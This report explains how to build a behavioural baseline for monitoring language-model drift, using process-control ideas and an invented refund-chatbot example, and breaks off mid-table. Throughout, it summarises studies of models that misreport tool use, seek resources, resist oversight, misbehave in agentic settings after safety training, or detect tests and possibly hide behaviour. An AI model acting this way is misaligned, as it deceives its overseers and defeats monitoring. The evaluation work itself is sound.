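# Building a behavioural baseline for a language model before monitoring begins

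## What a behavioural baseline is and why it comes first

A behavioural baseline is a measured record of how one language model, set up in one particular way, behaves on a fixed set of test situations, including the uncertainty of the measurements. Models change after release because providers update them, businesses train them further for specialised work, and operators alter settings to save time or money. People who monitor a model therefore need to measure its starting behaviour first, so that they can later tell whether it has changed.

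Suppose a team measures how often a model gives some unwanted kind of answer, and the rate is 0.4% one month and 0.9% the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the same two figures to show how little can be concluded from them. A language model's answers to the same question vary, and the second model that usually grades them makes mistakes. If the team collected 1,000 answers a month, the rates represent 4 bad answers and then 9. If 13 bad answers were divided at random between two months, the split would be at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. The team would need thousands of answers a month to tell the two rates apart with any confidence.

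The team does not know how far apart two readings of an unchanged model would be. It also cannot tell how much of the gap between the two months comes from the grader. If the two months had agreed, it would not know how large a change it might have missed. Kaplan compares this with using a laboratory scale that nobody has checked. A chemist weighs the same object twice, then a known weight, and only then trusts a difference between two samples. The baseline does part of that job for a model by recording what the readings look like before anything has changed.

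### The terms, with an invented example

A hypothetical online shop uses a language model to answer customers and worries that the model will promise refunds the shop's policy forbids.

A *scenario* is one situation put to the model to reveal the behaviour, for instance a customer who asks for a refund one day after the deadline. Some papers call this an item, a task or a stem. A *paraphrase* presents the same situation in different words, for instance with the customer writing more angrily, and does not count as a second scenario. A *run* is one independent attempt by the model at one scenario, in a fresh conversation. The *configuration* is everything that affects the answer: the model's weights, the system prompt that holds the shop's refund policy, the tool that looks up orders, the sampling and reasoning settings, and the software that serves the model. The *scorer* is the rule, person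 or model that sorts the answers. In this example, it is a second model with a written instruction to mark any answer that promises a forbidden refund. The *behaviour rate* is the share of runs that the scorer marks.

The invented shop writes 50 scenarios and runs each one 10 times. The scorer marks 40 of the 500 answers as promising a forbidden refund, a behaviour rate of 8%. The rate varies between scenarios. In 30 scenarios the assistant never made such a promise, in 10 it did so once, in 6 twice, in 2 four times and in 2 five times. The *baseline* is this whole distribution, with its uncertainty. For these 50 scenarios, the rate is 8%, give or take about 2 points. For refund disputes of this kind in general, the margin is nearly 4 points, because the 50 scenarios are only a sample of them.

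Some authors use "baseline" differently. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) uses "baseline behavioural drift" to mean the variation among answers when the same model is given the same prompt repeatedly. Even at temperature 0, which should remove randomness from the choice of words, the number of distinct answers from GPT-4o-mini was 24% of the number of runs. This small preprint counts any difference in wording, so it shows that text varies but gives little evidence about behaviour, since two differently worded refusals of a refund are the same behaviour. Variation among repeated runs is still one ingredient of a baseline as this report uses the term.

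### What a baseline claims

A baseline describes only the distribution of behaviour that one configuration produced on a given set of scenarios, scored in a given way. Shortening that to "the model does this 8% of the time" leaves out the configuration, scenarios and scoring method, and an early study of changing models shows why those details matter.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. On one task, identifying prime numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% on a set of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. But the June version called almost every number composite. It would have scored close to 100% on composites alone and close to zero on primes alone, so its 51.1% reflects the mix of numbers in the test as much as the model's behaviour. The drop also depended on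 the prompt, at 33 points with an instruction to reason step by step and fewer than 9 without it.

The scoring method can reverse the direction of a measured change. Chen and colleagues also gave the models 50 programming problems and counted how many answers ran and passed the tests without any editing. For GPT-4 the share dropped from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the testing site could not read. When the researchers removed everything but the code, the share rose from 52% to 70%. A team that had kept only the first score would have reported a large drop in programming ability.

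An overall rate can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a medical licensing exam changed by only 0.8 points between versions, yet 27.9% of its answers were different. This is why a baseline should keep the results for each scenario.

The paper's most useful numbers for deciding what counts as change come from an opinion survey of 1,506 questions. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. Chen and colleagues also gave the survey to each version again, and the answers changed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. The 27% shift is far larger than either, so randomness alone is a poor explanation. The June version's rate was more than double the March version's, so a margin of error taken from the March version would have been too tight for the June one.

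A *null test* compares two independent samples from one configuration, so the true difference is zero and any observed difference is noise. Kaplan calls the two self-disagreement rates the closest published counterpart to his own null test, and adds that none of the studies of deployed models he reviews, including this one, states how small a change it could have detected. *ChatLog* (2023), another of those studies, kept daily and monthly records of ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report that it found mostly shifts below 5%. Readers most need to know how much an unchanged model's results would have varied when the shifts are that small.

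### Phase I and Phase II

Factories face this problem too. Silicon wafers vary in thickness even when the machine making them works properly, so an engineer has to decide when a thick one indicates a fault. The control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised in 1924 and described in a 1931 book, plots measurements over time against an upper and a lower limit. Variation within the limits counts as *common-cause* variation, the ordinary scatter of the process. A point outside them suggests an *assignable cause*, something specific that someone can find and perhaps remove.

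Statistical process control, the discipline that grew from these charts, divides the work into two phases. In *Phase I*, the practitioner collects observations in time order and studies them in retrospect to learn how the process varies and to define its normal state. In *Phase II*, the practitioner checks new observations against that state. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) traces the names to a 1976 paper. It also adds a Phase 0 before them, for deciding what to measure and how and for testing the measuring system, and a Phase III after them, for keeping the model of the process and its limits up to date.

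Building a baseline is Phase I work. The invented shop's 500 runs are its reference sample, and next month's runs on the same scenarios will be Phase II. *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring* (Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues, 2014) describes Phase I as a search for stability, which takes more than collecting and averaging data. The analyst looks for unusual results, traces their causes, removes the results those causes produced and estimates the normal state from the rest. If the shop's order-lookup tool failed one afternoon and the assistant guessed instead, the shop should find this out and repeat those runs. If it finds no cause for a bad afternoon, it should keep those runs, since they may be part of how the system normally behaves.

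Industrial practitioners often skip this step. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) cites the usual rule of thumb, 20 to 25 samples of four or five observations each from a "steady state" period, and remarks that most users without extensive statistical training simply assume that the state is steady. Shewhart considered choosing the reference sample the hardest part of the process. The length of the period matters as well as the number of observations, and Jones-Farmer and colleagues advise sampling for long enough to capture both slow and fast variation. A similar concern applies to language models. Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. A baseline made in one sitting on one server would miss that variation, and the first measurement on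 another server could look like a change in the model.

Errors made in Phase I also persist. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) warns that treating the Phase I estimate as the exact truth can badly degrade a chart, especially when the reference sample is short. Suppose the invented shop's true rate on its 50 scenarios is 10%, but the baseline was measured as 8%. Every later month will then look slightly too high, and careful monitoring will not correct the baseline. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) distinguishes a charting method's average performance across all possible reference samples from the performance of a single chart built from one sample, which is what matters to the shop.

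A factory engineer measures new wafers every day, but a language model tester can run the same 50 scenarios again and compare the results scenario by scenario. This *paired comparison* removes the differences between easy and hard scenarios from the result. The tester is at a disadvantage to the engineer, though, because a provider can change a hosted model without announcing it.

The team also has to choose a reference point. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes keeping a model's response distributions and computing a distance $D$ between them, either $D(\hat{p}_t, \hat{p}_{t-1})$, which compares this period with the previous one, or $D(\hat{p}_t, \hat{p}_0)$, which compares it with the first. Here $\hat{p}_t$ is the estimated distribution of responses in period $t$. If the shop's rate rises by one point a month, the month-on-month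 distance may never stand out from the noise, but after six months the distance from the start is six points. Only the second comparison needs a baseline, which the team has to record while the original configuration still exists. Once a provider withdraws a version, nobody outside can measure it. Chen and colleagues could test the March version against the June version because OpenAI was still serving both.

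### Normal is not the same as acceptable

In process control, "in control" means stable. A machine can consistently produce wafers of the wrong thickness, and its chart will show no problem. Engineers therefore distinguish *control limits*, which they calculate from the past behaviour of the process, from *specification limits*, which are the requirements for the product. Jones-Farmer and colleagues treat the ability to meet specifications as a separate question within Phase I.

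A language model can also behave badly while matching its baseline. Kaplan gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 35 plainly harmful requests from a standard benchmark before modifying it. The model refused 87% and complied with the other 13%. That is a valid baseline, and a later reading of 13% would count as no change. The 2023 comparison contains a starker example. Chen and colleagues wrapped 100 sensitive questions in a well-known jailbreak, a text that tricks a model into dropping its restrictions. GPT-3.5 answered 100% of them directly in March and 96% in June. A monitor set to detect change would have had almost nothing to report, even though the model failed nearly every time.

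So the invented shop also has to decide how many wrongly promised refunds it will tolerate. This limit can't be measured from the assistant's behaviour, because it depends on what such a promise costs and what the shop owes its customers. If the limit is 1%, the assistant's rate of 8% is too high on the first day, and the shop should repair the assistant before setting up any monitoring. The repaired assistant is a new configuration and needs a new baseline. A drift alarm can also go off when the assistant improves. A fall from 8% to 3% is a real change that somebody should look into, even though nobody would complain about it.

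### The state of practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also known as NIST AI 800-4, examines how organisations watch AI systems after release. It draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, and concludes that "best practices, validated methodologies, and common terminology" are still nascent. It lists establishing performance baselines and thresholds among the gaps in checking whether a system continues to work as intended. Workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review once a baseline exists, and one complained that people in the field ignore the uncertainty of their measurements.

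This is evidence about what practitioners say they lack. Rao and colleagues sorted remarks and excerpts into themes and tested no monitoring method, so the report cannot show that any given method fails. Its literature search also stopped in June 2025. It does suggest that useful work from outside AI may be going unnoticed because it uses different terms, and the decades of writing on Phase I fit that description rather well. Another complaint from the workshops was that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Process control offers less help with this problem, which comes before any of the statistics.

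## Choosing the behaviours and writing the scenarios

To build a baseline, a team lists the behaviours that concern it and decides which kinds of answer would show each one, so that it can count them. It writes scenarios and rewords them, reviews them, tries them on the model, and repairs or discards those that could not reveal a change. Kaplan's study is a useful example because it describes most of these steps, including a pilot whose most striking result shrank when he repeated it.

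Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Qwen can reason in writing before it replies, while Llama replies directly. He used three sets of questions, which he calls batteries. One tests self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down options that would give it more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. Another tests whether the model accepts its operator's right to stop or modify it. Each of these two batteries has 180 questions, made from 30 scenarios in six wordings. The third battery is the 35 harmful requests mentioned earlier, which come from the HarmBench benchmark and have one wording each.

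Kaplan then deliberately made some versions of both models worse by *fine-tuning* them, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. He used 6,000 medical questions with answers. In one version every answer was correct, and in the others a known share, from 1% to 100%, was subtly harmful. He mostly compared the harmful versions with the all-correct one, because fine-tuning on harmless material can change a model too. He knew which versions had received harmful advice, so he could check whether he could detect the effect with his questions, which a team can't do if it runs its scenarios on only one unchanged model.

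### Why one behaviour is not enough

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a pilot with 47 scenarios covering seven behaviours. Besides the three above, these included holding to a correct answer when the user pushes back, admitting errors, and ignoring instructions planted in a tool's output. When he fine-tuned Qwen only on harmful advice, self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the second result was borderline. The overall rate of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from -8.2 to +2.4, so he would have reported no detectable change from that figure alone.

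Averaging explains much of this. If seven behaviours count equally, a fall of 18 points in one lowers the average by only 2.6 points when the others don't change. In the pilot, two behaviours fell, so small rises elsewhere must have offset part of the loss. The average also includes noise from all seven behaviours, so a large change in one can easily go unnoticed.

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study because of these results, and wrote new scenarios for both. On the new scenarios, self-interest fell by 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. Some shrinkage is normal after a choice like his, because small pilots give noisy estimates and chance has probably exaggerated the largest apparent fall. That exaggeration doesn't carry over to new scenarios. The pilot's interval for self-interest ran from about 7 to 30 points, so the two estimates are compatible, and the different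 questions may account for some of the gap. A team can use a pilot to choose what to measure, but it should take the baseline from fresh runs, and from fresh scenarios if it picked the behaviour for its large effect.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) gives another example of a change concentrated in one domain. It describes four small models that were fine-tuned on well-behaved examples from one domain, such as privacy, and then tested across several. Bad answers increased mainly in the domain of the training examples. The clearest exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose rate of bad answers about privacy reached 13% after training on safety examples, still far below the 31.2% it reached after training on privacy examples. A general test of good behaviour could easily miss a shift like this.

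The list should also include the opposite of each worry. The invented shop fears that its assistant will promise forbidden refunds. An assistant that refused every refund, even those the shop owes, would score a perfect 0% on that behaviour but anger customers. GPT-4 was similarly one-sided in 2023, when it called nearly every number composite. The shop needs a second set of scenarios where the customer is owed a refund, with a separate rate.

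A team's initial list of behaviours will still have gaps. OpenAI tracks around 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Most are easy to think of, such as fabricating facts or helping with violence, but one is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that this appeared with GPT-5.1, and that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. A team without such an audit can at least read a batch of ordinary conversations before settling its list.

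### Why one format is not enough

A model can behave differently when it is chatting and when it is working with tools. By Kaplan's account, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and then behaved badly on six evaluations, including one for sabotage. Further safety training on chat conversations made the model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent, taking actions instead of just answering. The chat tests resembled the safety training, so they measured the part of the model's behaviour that the training had repaired.

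*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar failure that appeared when only the system prompt changed. In the study, narrow fine-tuning first made versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned, and the models were then trained further on helpful, honest and harmless answers. After 10,000 such examples, the GPT-4.1 version gave no misaligned answers in the standard test, but it still gave a substantial number under a system prompt about coding.

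A baseline needs scenarios in the formats that the deployed model will meet. Kaplan's pilot included agent tasks with scripted tools, but his main experiments used only chat, which he lists as a limitation. For the invented shop, the scenarios need to include the order-lookup tool. If the customer states the correct purchase date in every scenario, an assistant that has stopped checking the order record will look the same as before. Some scenarios should leave the date out or have the customer give a wrong one, so that the assistant has to check the record.

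### Answer categories and review

The team defines the categories of answer for each behaviour before seeing any answers. Kaplan sorts replies about self-interest by whether the model seeks the extra resource, declines it or hedges, and counts only declining as acceptable. For oversight, the model can accept, accept with conditions or refuse, and only accepting without conditions counts as acceptable. Under these rules, a shift from declining to hedging lowers the acceptable rate as much as a shift from declining to seeking the resource. A team that stores the category of each answer can tell these shifts apart later.

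The invented shop's scorer marks only answers that promise a forbidden refund. "I'm sure we can sort something out" is not a promise, but a customer may well take it as one. If the shop records such answers in a separate category, its rate stays at 8% and it can still see whether vague reassurance becomes more common.

Kaplan's categories also lacked one for replies that mistakenly discussed the user's situation instead of the model's own, so his scorer assigned them to one of the existing categories. When he excluded these replies, Qwen with reasoning off lost between 10% and 17% of its paired replies, and Llama lost between 24% and 30%. His main findings held, but three marginal ones did not. A "takes no position" category would have revealed the problem from the start, and a high count in it would point to badly written scenarios.

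Before using any scenario, Kaplan reviewed it against four criteria:

1. No reasonable reviewer would dispute which answer is the acceptable one.
2. If the right answer depends on who has authority, the setting establishes that authority, for instance through the system prompt. A claim by the user is not enough.
3. For self-interest, the model fails if it seeks, argues for, takes, conceals or accepts more than its task needs.
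4. A chat question doesn't ask the model to do something it cannot do in a chat, such as send an email. It asks what the model would do.

The first criterion would remove some scenarios from the shop's list. If a parcel arrived late through the shop's fault and the customer then missed the refund deadline by a day, sensible people will disagree about the right answer. The shop should either settle the point in its policy or drop the scenario, because otherwise the baseline will record the scorer's opinion. Under the second criterion, a customer's claim that a manager has already agreed makes a good test only if the system prompt states who may grant exceptions and how the assistant would know. The fourth criterion has a drawback, since what a model says it would do may differ from what it does when it has the tools. Kaplan also reviewed the scenarios alone and calls the categories his own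 judgment. A second reviewer, working separately, would show where the acceptable answer is less obvious than the writer thought.

A more systematic way to write scenarios is to build them from parts. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research when working as assistants inside an AI company. They built each scenario by choosing a setting for four factors: the goal of the research, the method, whether the research would alter the tested model, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. This let them change one factor and keep the others fixed. The shop could do the same with the reason for the refund, the length of the delay, and whether the customer claims to have permission already. If the rate rises later, the shop can see which kind of case is responsible. However,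 scenarios that share most of their parts are not very independent, so a grid of them contains less information than its size suggests.

In the UK study, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the user and made up the results of tool calls during the conversation. The researchers had told it to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes altered harmless tasks to do so. In one case it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training a model to solve homework problems instead of teaching, which the tested models sometimes refused. This improvisation makes later results harder to compare with a baseline, because the simulated user may present a different situation next month. Fixed messages avoid this problem, but if later turns have to depend on the model's answers, the record of the configuration should include the simulated user and its instructions.

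### How much the wording matters

A scenario tested in one wording gives a result only for that wording. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measured how much rewording a problem can affect whether models answer it correctly. They had a language model reword 500 problems from each of three mathematics and general knowledge benchmarks without changing the answers, which left an average of about 20 usable versions of each problem. Eight open models then answered every version once.

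The researchers counted a problem towards a model's worst-case accuracy only if the model answered every version correctly, and towards its best-case accuracy if it answered at least one correctly. The gap between the two averaged 74.7 points. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, with a worst case of 38.2% and a best case of 99.2%.

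A team should not expect its own rate to swing by 75 points after a rewording, because a model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of 20 versions correctly would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, even though its average accuracy would still be 95%. The gap does show that rewording changes the results of many individual problems. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% of originally correct answers wrong, compared with 11.7% for changes to whitespace. The most damaging changes were largely the same across the eight models.

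These figures are an imperfect guide to behaviour. The study measured correctness on questions with a single right answer, and nobody has shown that rewording affects refusals or promises in the same way. Language models checked that each rewording preserved the answer and also marked the results, but their judgments were not compared with human ones. Thakur and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to remove randomness, but Nicholson's repeated prompts to GPT-4o-mini suggest that some can remain, so a few of the flips may be ordinary variation between runs.

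Even so, one wording per scenario seems too few. Thakur and colleagues found that a single rewording exposed only 30% of the problems whose result changed under the full set of rewordings. Five rewordings exposed 74%, and eight exposed 88%. Kaplan's six wordings therefore seem reasonable, though his questions were of a different kind. He had a language model write the wordings from a checklist and reviewed each one.

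Reviewers should check whether somebody who saw only the new wording would expect the same answer from the model. "Half an hour" can replace "30 minutes". In the shop's case, "I'm a day past the deadline" can't become "I think I've only just missed it", because the second customer might be wrong and still be entitled to a refund. The second message is a new scenario, possibly a good one, and the shop should count it as one. An angrier message from the same customer is still a paraphrase because the policy doesn't depend on the customer's mood. The shop should keep the results for each wording so that it can see whether the assistant gives in more often when the customer is angry.

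### The pilot, and what to throw away

A pilot shows whether the model understands the scenarios, whether the categories fit its answers, and whether its scores can still rise or fall. The usual advice is to discard scenarios that every run passes or every run fails. Kaplan recommends writing questions so that the model's starting score is not near either end of the scale. In his study, Qwen with reasoning on already gave the acceptable answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, so the study could hardly have detected an improvement.

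This advice needs care when applied to a baseline. In 30 of the invented shop's 50 scenarios, the assistant never promised a forbidden refund in 10 runs. If the shop dropped these scenarios, the same 40 bad answers would come from 200 runs instead of 500, and the rate would rise from 8% to 20% with no change in the assistant. The shop would also lose the scenarios in which a new fault would be easiest to notice. Ten clean runs are also weak evidence that a scenario is free of the fault, because a scenario in which the assistant fails 5% of the time will produce ten clean runs about 60% of the time.

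The team should drop a scenario if no plausible change in the model would alter its result. To check, the team can run the pilot on a version of the model that it has made worse, as Kaplan did with harmful advice. The shop can do this more easily by deleting the refund policy from the system prompt and running the scenarios again. If the assistant now promises refunds in a scenario, that scenario can detect at least this fault, and the shop should keep it even though its normal rate is zero. If the assistant still never promises refunds, the shop should look for the reason. The request may be so outrageous that any model would decline it. A scenario that the assistant fails in every run can't show it getting worse, so only a few of these are worth keeping, to show improvement.

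Without such a trial, a rate of zero is hard to interpret. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. An automated grader flagged some conversations, but people who read a sample of these judged every one a false alarm. The models may have had no inclination to sabotage the work. The researchers also allow that a model with that inclination might act on it only when confident that nobody would catch it, and their scenarios could not rule this out. Because they counted refusals separately, they could also report that two of the models often refused to help with the research at all.

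Evaluators should choose what to keep before measuring the baseline. They should measure it on new runs, because scenarios that look sensitive in a pilot do so partly by chance, as self-interest did in Kaplan's pilot.

### Scenarios from real use

A team can take situations from its own records instead of inventing them. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI drew random ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grader then searched each reply for misbehaviour. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

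Real conversations cover what users actually do, including things nobody thought to test. Where the rate of some disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, replaying real conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Using difficult prompts, which OpenAI had collected because they once caused trouble, gave the right direction in 7 of the 13. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, but it also reported that across all 20 behaviours tracked for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

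Rare behaviours are where a random sample struggles. If a behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, a sample of $n$ contains at least one case with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np},$$

which reaches 95% when $np$ is about 3. With 100,000 conversations, the behaviour has to occur in about 3 of every 100,000 for the team to be fairly sure of seeing it even once. Somebody who writes scenarios can go straight to the rare case. If one in 500 of the invented shop's conversations concerned a late refund, the shop would have to sort through about 25,000 of them to find 50 scenarios.

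Written scenarios can't show how often something happens in practice. The shop's 8% is the rate among the refund disputes it chose to write, not the share of all customers who receive a false promise. A sensible shop would keep a written set for the behaviour it fears and a smaller random sample of real conversations to find behaviour it didn't expect, and would report the two rates separately.

Privacy limits who can use real conversations and which ones they can use. OpenAI included only conversations from users who had allowed it to use their data for improving models, and removed identifying details automatically. It left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only the remaining traffic. The shop would have to replace names, addresses and order numbers, and make sure its lookup tool recognises the new numbers.

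Outsiders can't see a provider's records, but they can use public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. For three recent models, the estimated rates of misbehaviour were on average within a factor of about three of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agent work than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and old, short chats differ greatly from long tasks with tools.

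Repeating a real conversation exactly can be hard because the text stays the same while the environment changes. For example, an order that a customer asked about may have since arrived, or a web page that the model read may have changed. Williams and colleagues trace many of their largest errors to differences between the replayed environment and the real one. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2.

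The researchers had another model imitate the tools in conversations where their own staff used a coding agent. A GPT-5.4 judge, shown a real and an imitated continuation side by side, took the imitated one for real only 11.6% of the time. The share rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after they gave the imitator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Flaws in the imitation matter less for a baseline than for a forecast, because the team compares one replay with another and a constant flaw affects both. The team does have to freeze the imitation so that its flaws stay constant.

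### When the model recognises the test

Another weakness of written scenarios is that they look like tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. For every traditional test, it classified at least 98.9% of the conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions.

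Better imitation removes some of these clues. Souly and colleagues distinguish between recognising the environment, for instance from a tool response that looks fake, and recognising the task. They rebuilt the environment of a real coding assistant and ran ordinary tasks in it. When they paired these conversations with real ones, the best model picked out the test 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sabotage scenarios in the same environment still looked like tests because the situation itself was unusual. Refund disputes are common, so the invented shop's scenarios should be easier to make realistic. They can copy the length, spelling and missing details of its customers' real messages.

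*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use, using 746 conversations drawn from both. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. The researchers asked each model directly, so they treat the result as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. They did not measure whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

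In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) describe the evidence as mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. They report that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) wrote the beginning of a model's reasoning to vary whether it mentioned being in a test, and found a limited effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such mentions caused one model, Kimi K2.5, to refuse more requests on the FORTRESS benchmark. OpenAI states in a March 2026 post with Apollo Research that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

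Other researchers have altered a model's internal activity along a direction that seems to represent "this is a test", and have seen its behaviour change. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that this direction may overlap with whatever drives refusals, so the intervention could change behaviour for reasons unrelated to awareness. The effect of test awareness probably depends on the model and the behaviour, and nobody can assume that it is zero for a new model.

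Kaplan had two other models rate how much his questions looked like tests, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. Across the 30 self-interest scenarios, the more test-like ones changed no more and no less than the others after harmful fine-tuning. He also counted how often Qwen mentioned a test in its reasoning. The rate was highest, at 75%, when he placed 100 harmful medical answers in the conversation before each question, and the model's behaviour didn't change in that condition. This is some evidence that test awareness did not create his results, but weaker evidence that awareness has no effect, because nearly all his questions looked like tests and he had no real ones for comparison. He accepts that a model deliberately hiding its behaviour could defeat the method.

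A baseline is still usable if the model sometimes suspects a test, as long as that awareness stays constant, because later measurements will have the same bias. But awareness varies between models. In the sabotage study by Souly and colleagues, with reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7%. The shop should therefore count such remarks when it records the baseline and at every later measurement. If the assistant's rate of forbidden promises falls after an update while its remarks about tests double, it may only have become better at spotting the scenarios. A low count is less informative, particularly for models that don't reason before answering. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models mentioned a test less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour did not clearly suggest that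 they were unaware of it.

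## Fixing the configuration and the scoring

Most numbers in a baseline, including how often the model mentions a test, depend on settings such as whether it reasons and for how long. The team should therefore write down every setting before the first run and keep them all fixed until the last. They should do the same for the scoring, because a change in scoring can look exactly like a change in the model.

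### The configuration record

A good record lets a stranger repeat the measurement without asking questions. The invented shop's record might look like this:

| Setting | What to record | Invented shop's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact dated version, or a fingerprint of the weights if the team hosts the model | The provider's dated version name |
| System prompt | Full text | The prompt with the refund policy in it |
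| Tools | The descriptions the model sees and the data behind them | Order lookup, with a frozen copy of the test orders |
| Sampling | Temperature and every other setting, including defaults | Temperature 0.7, the rest at the provider's defaults |
| Reasoning | On or off, and the limit on its length | On, with a limit of 4,000 tokens |
| Unfinished answers | What the team does when a run ends without an answer | Count them separately and don't repeat them (none in the 500 runs) |
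| Serving | Provider or server, hardware, software version, caching | The provider's own service, caching off |
| Scorer | Model version, settings, full prompt, rule for unreadable output | Dated version, temperature 0, the written instruction |

A provider can attach a model's general name to a new version at any time, so the name alone does not identify the version tested. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A record containing only the general name would show no change of configuration between the two tests.

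The system prompt can matter as much as the model. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, tested 14 models, each with three prompt setups. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversation questions, the prompt setup accounted for 55.7% of the variation among the 42 combinations, and the choice of model accounted for the rest. On another set of questions, the prompt setup accounted for none of the variation, so a team can't assume that a small edit to the prompt is harmless.

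Some services cache responses, which means they save a response and return the saved copy when the same request comes in again. Anand sent each answer to the scoring models three times to see how much their marks varied. At first 99.8% of the repeats came back as exact copies, so the marks appeared to have no random variation. If this happened to the shop, its ten runs of a scenario would be one run copied nine times. Anand noticed the problem only because the log included the identifier of each response, which a team should store along with the time and the version.

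The rule for handling unfinished answers can affect the result more than the behaviour under study does. Kaplan let Qwen use up to 8,000 tokens (word fragments) for its reasoning and answer combined. If it ran out of tokens before answering, he discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. The original model almost never ran out. The version he fine-tuned on correct medical advice ran out at least once on 30% of the questions, and the version fine-tuned on harmful advice did so on 40%. His rule therefore removed many attempts from the fine-tuned models and almost none from the original. In a later experiment, the runs that reached the limit looked somewhat worse than those that finished, although the difference could have been due to chance.

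Counting unfinished answers as failures can also distort the result. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared several wordings of the instructions for a multiple-choice knowledge test. The wording accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. An additional wording left out the request to answer with a letter, so many replies ran past the length limit. If those replies had been counted as wrong, wording would have accounted for 70% of the uncertainty. It is safer to put unfinished answers in their own category and report how many there are.

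### One model with reasoning on and off

Kaplan's main result shows how much can depend on one entry in this record, the reasoning setting. He asked the self-interest questions of the Qwen versions he had fine-tuned on medical advice, first with reasoning on and then with it off. The first three results columns in the table show the difference in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, from the version trained only on correct advice. The last two columns show how often the model gave harmful answers to medical questions it had not seen in training.

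| Harmful share of the training answers | Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning on | Self-interest: Qwen, reasoning off | Self-interest: Llama | Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0.0 | -4.7 | not tested | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | -0.9 | -15.0 | not tested | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | -1.2 | -30.4 | -18.6 | 2% | 42% |
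| 90% | -8.7 | -36.1 | -26.5 | 4% | 51% |
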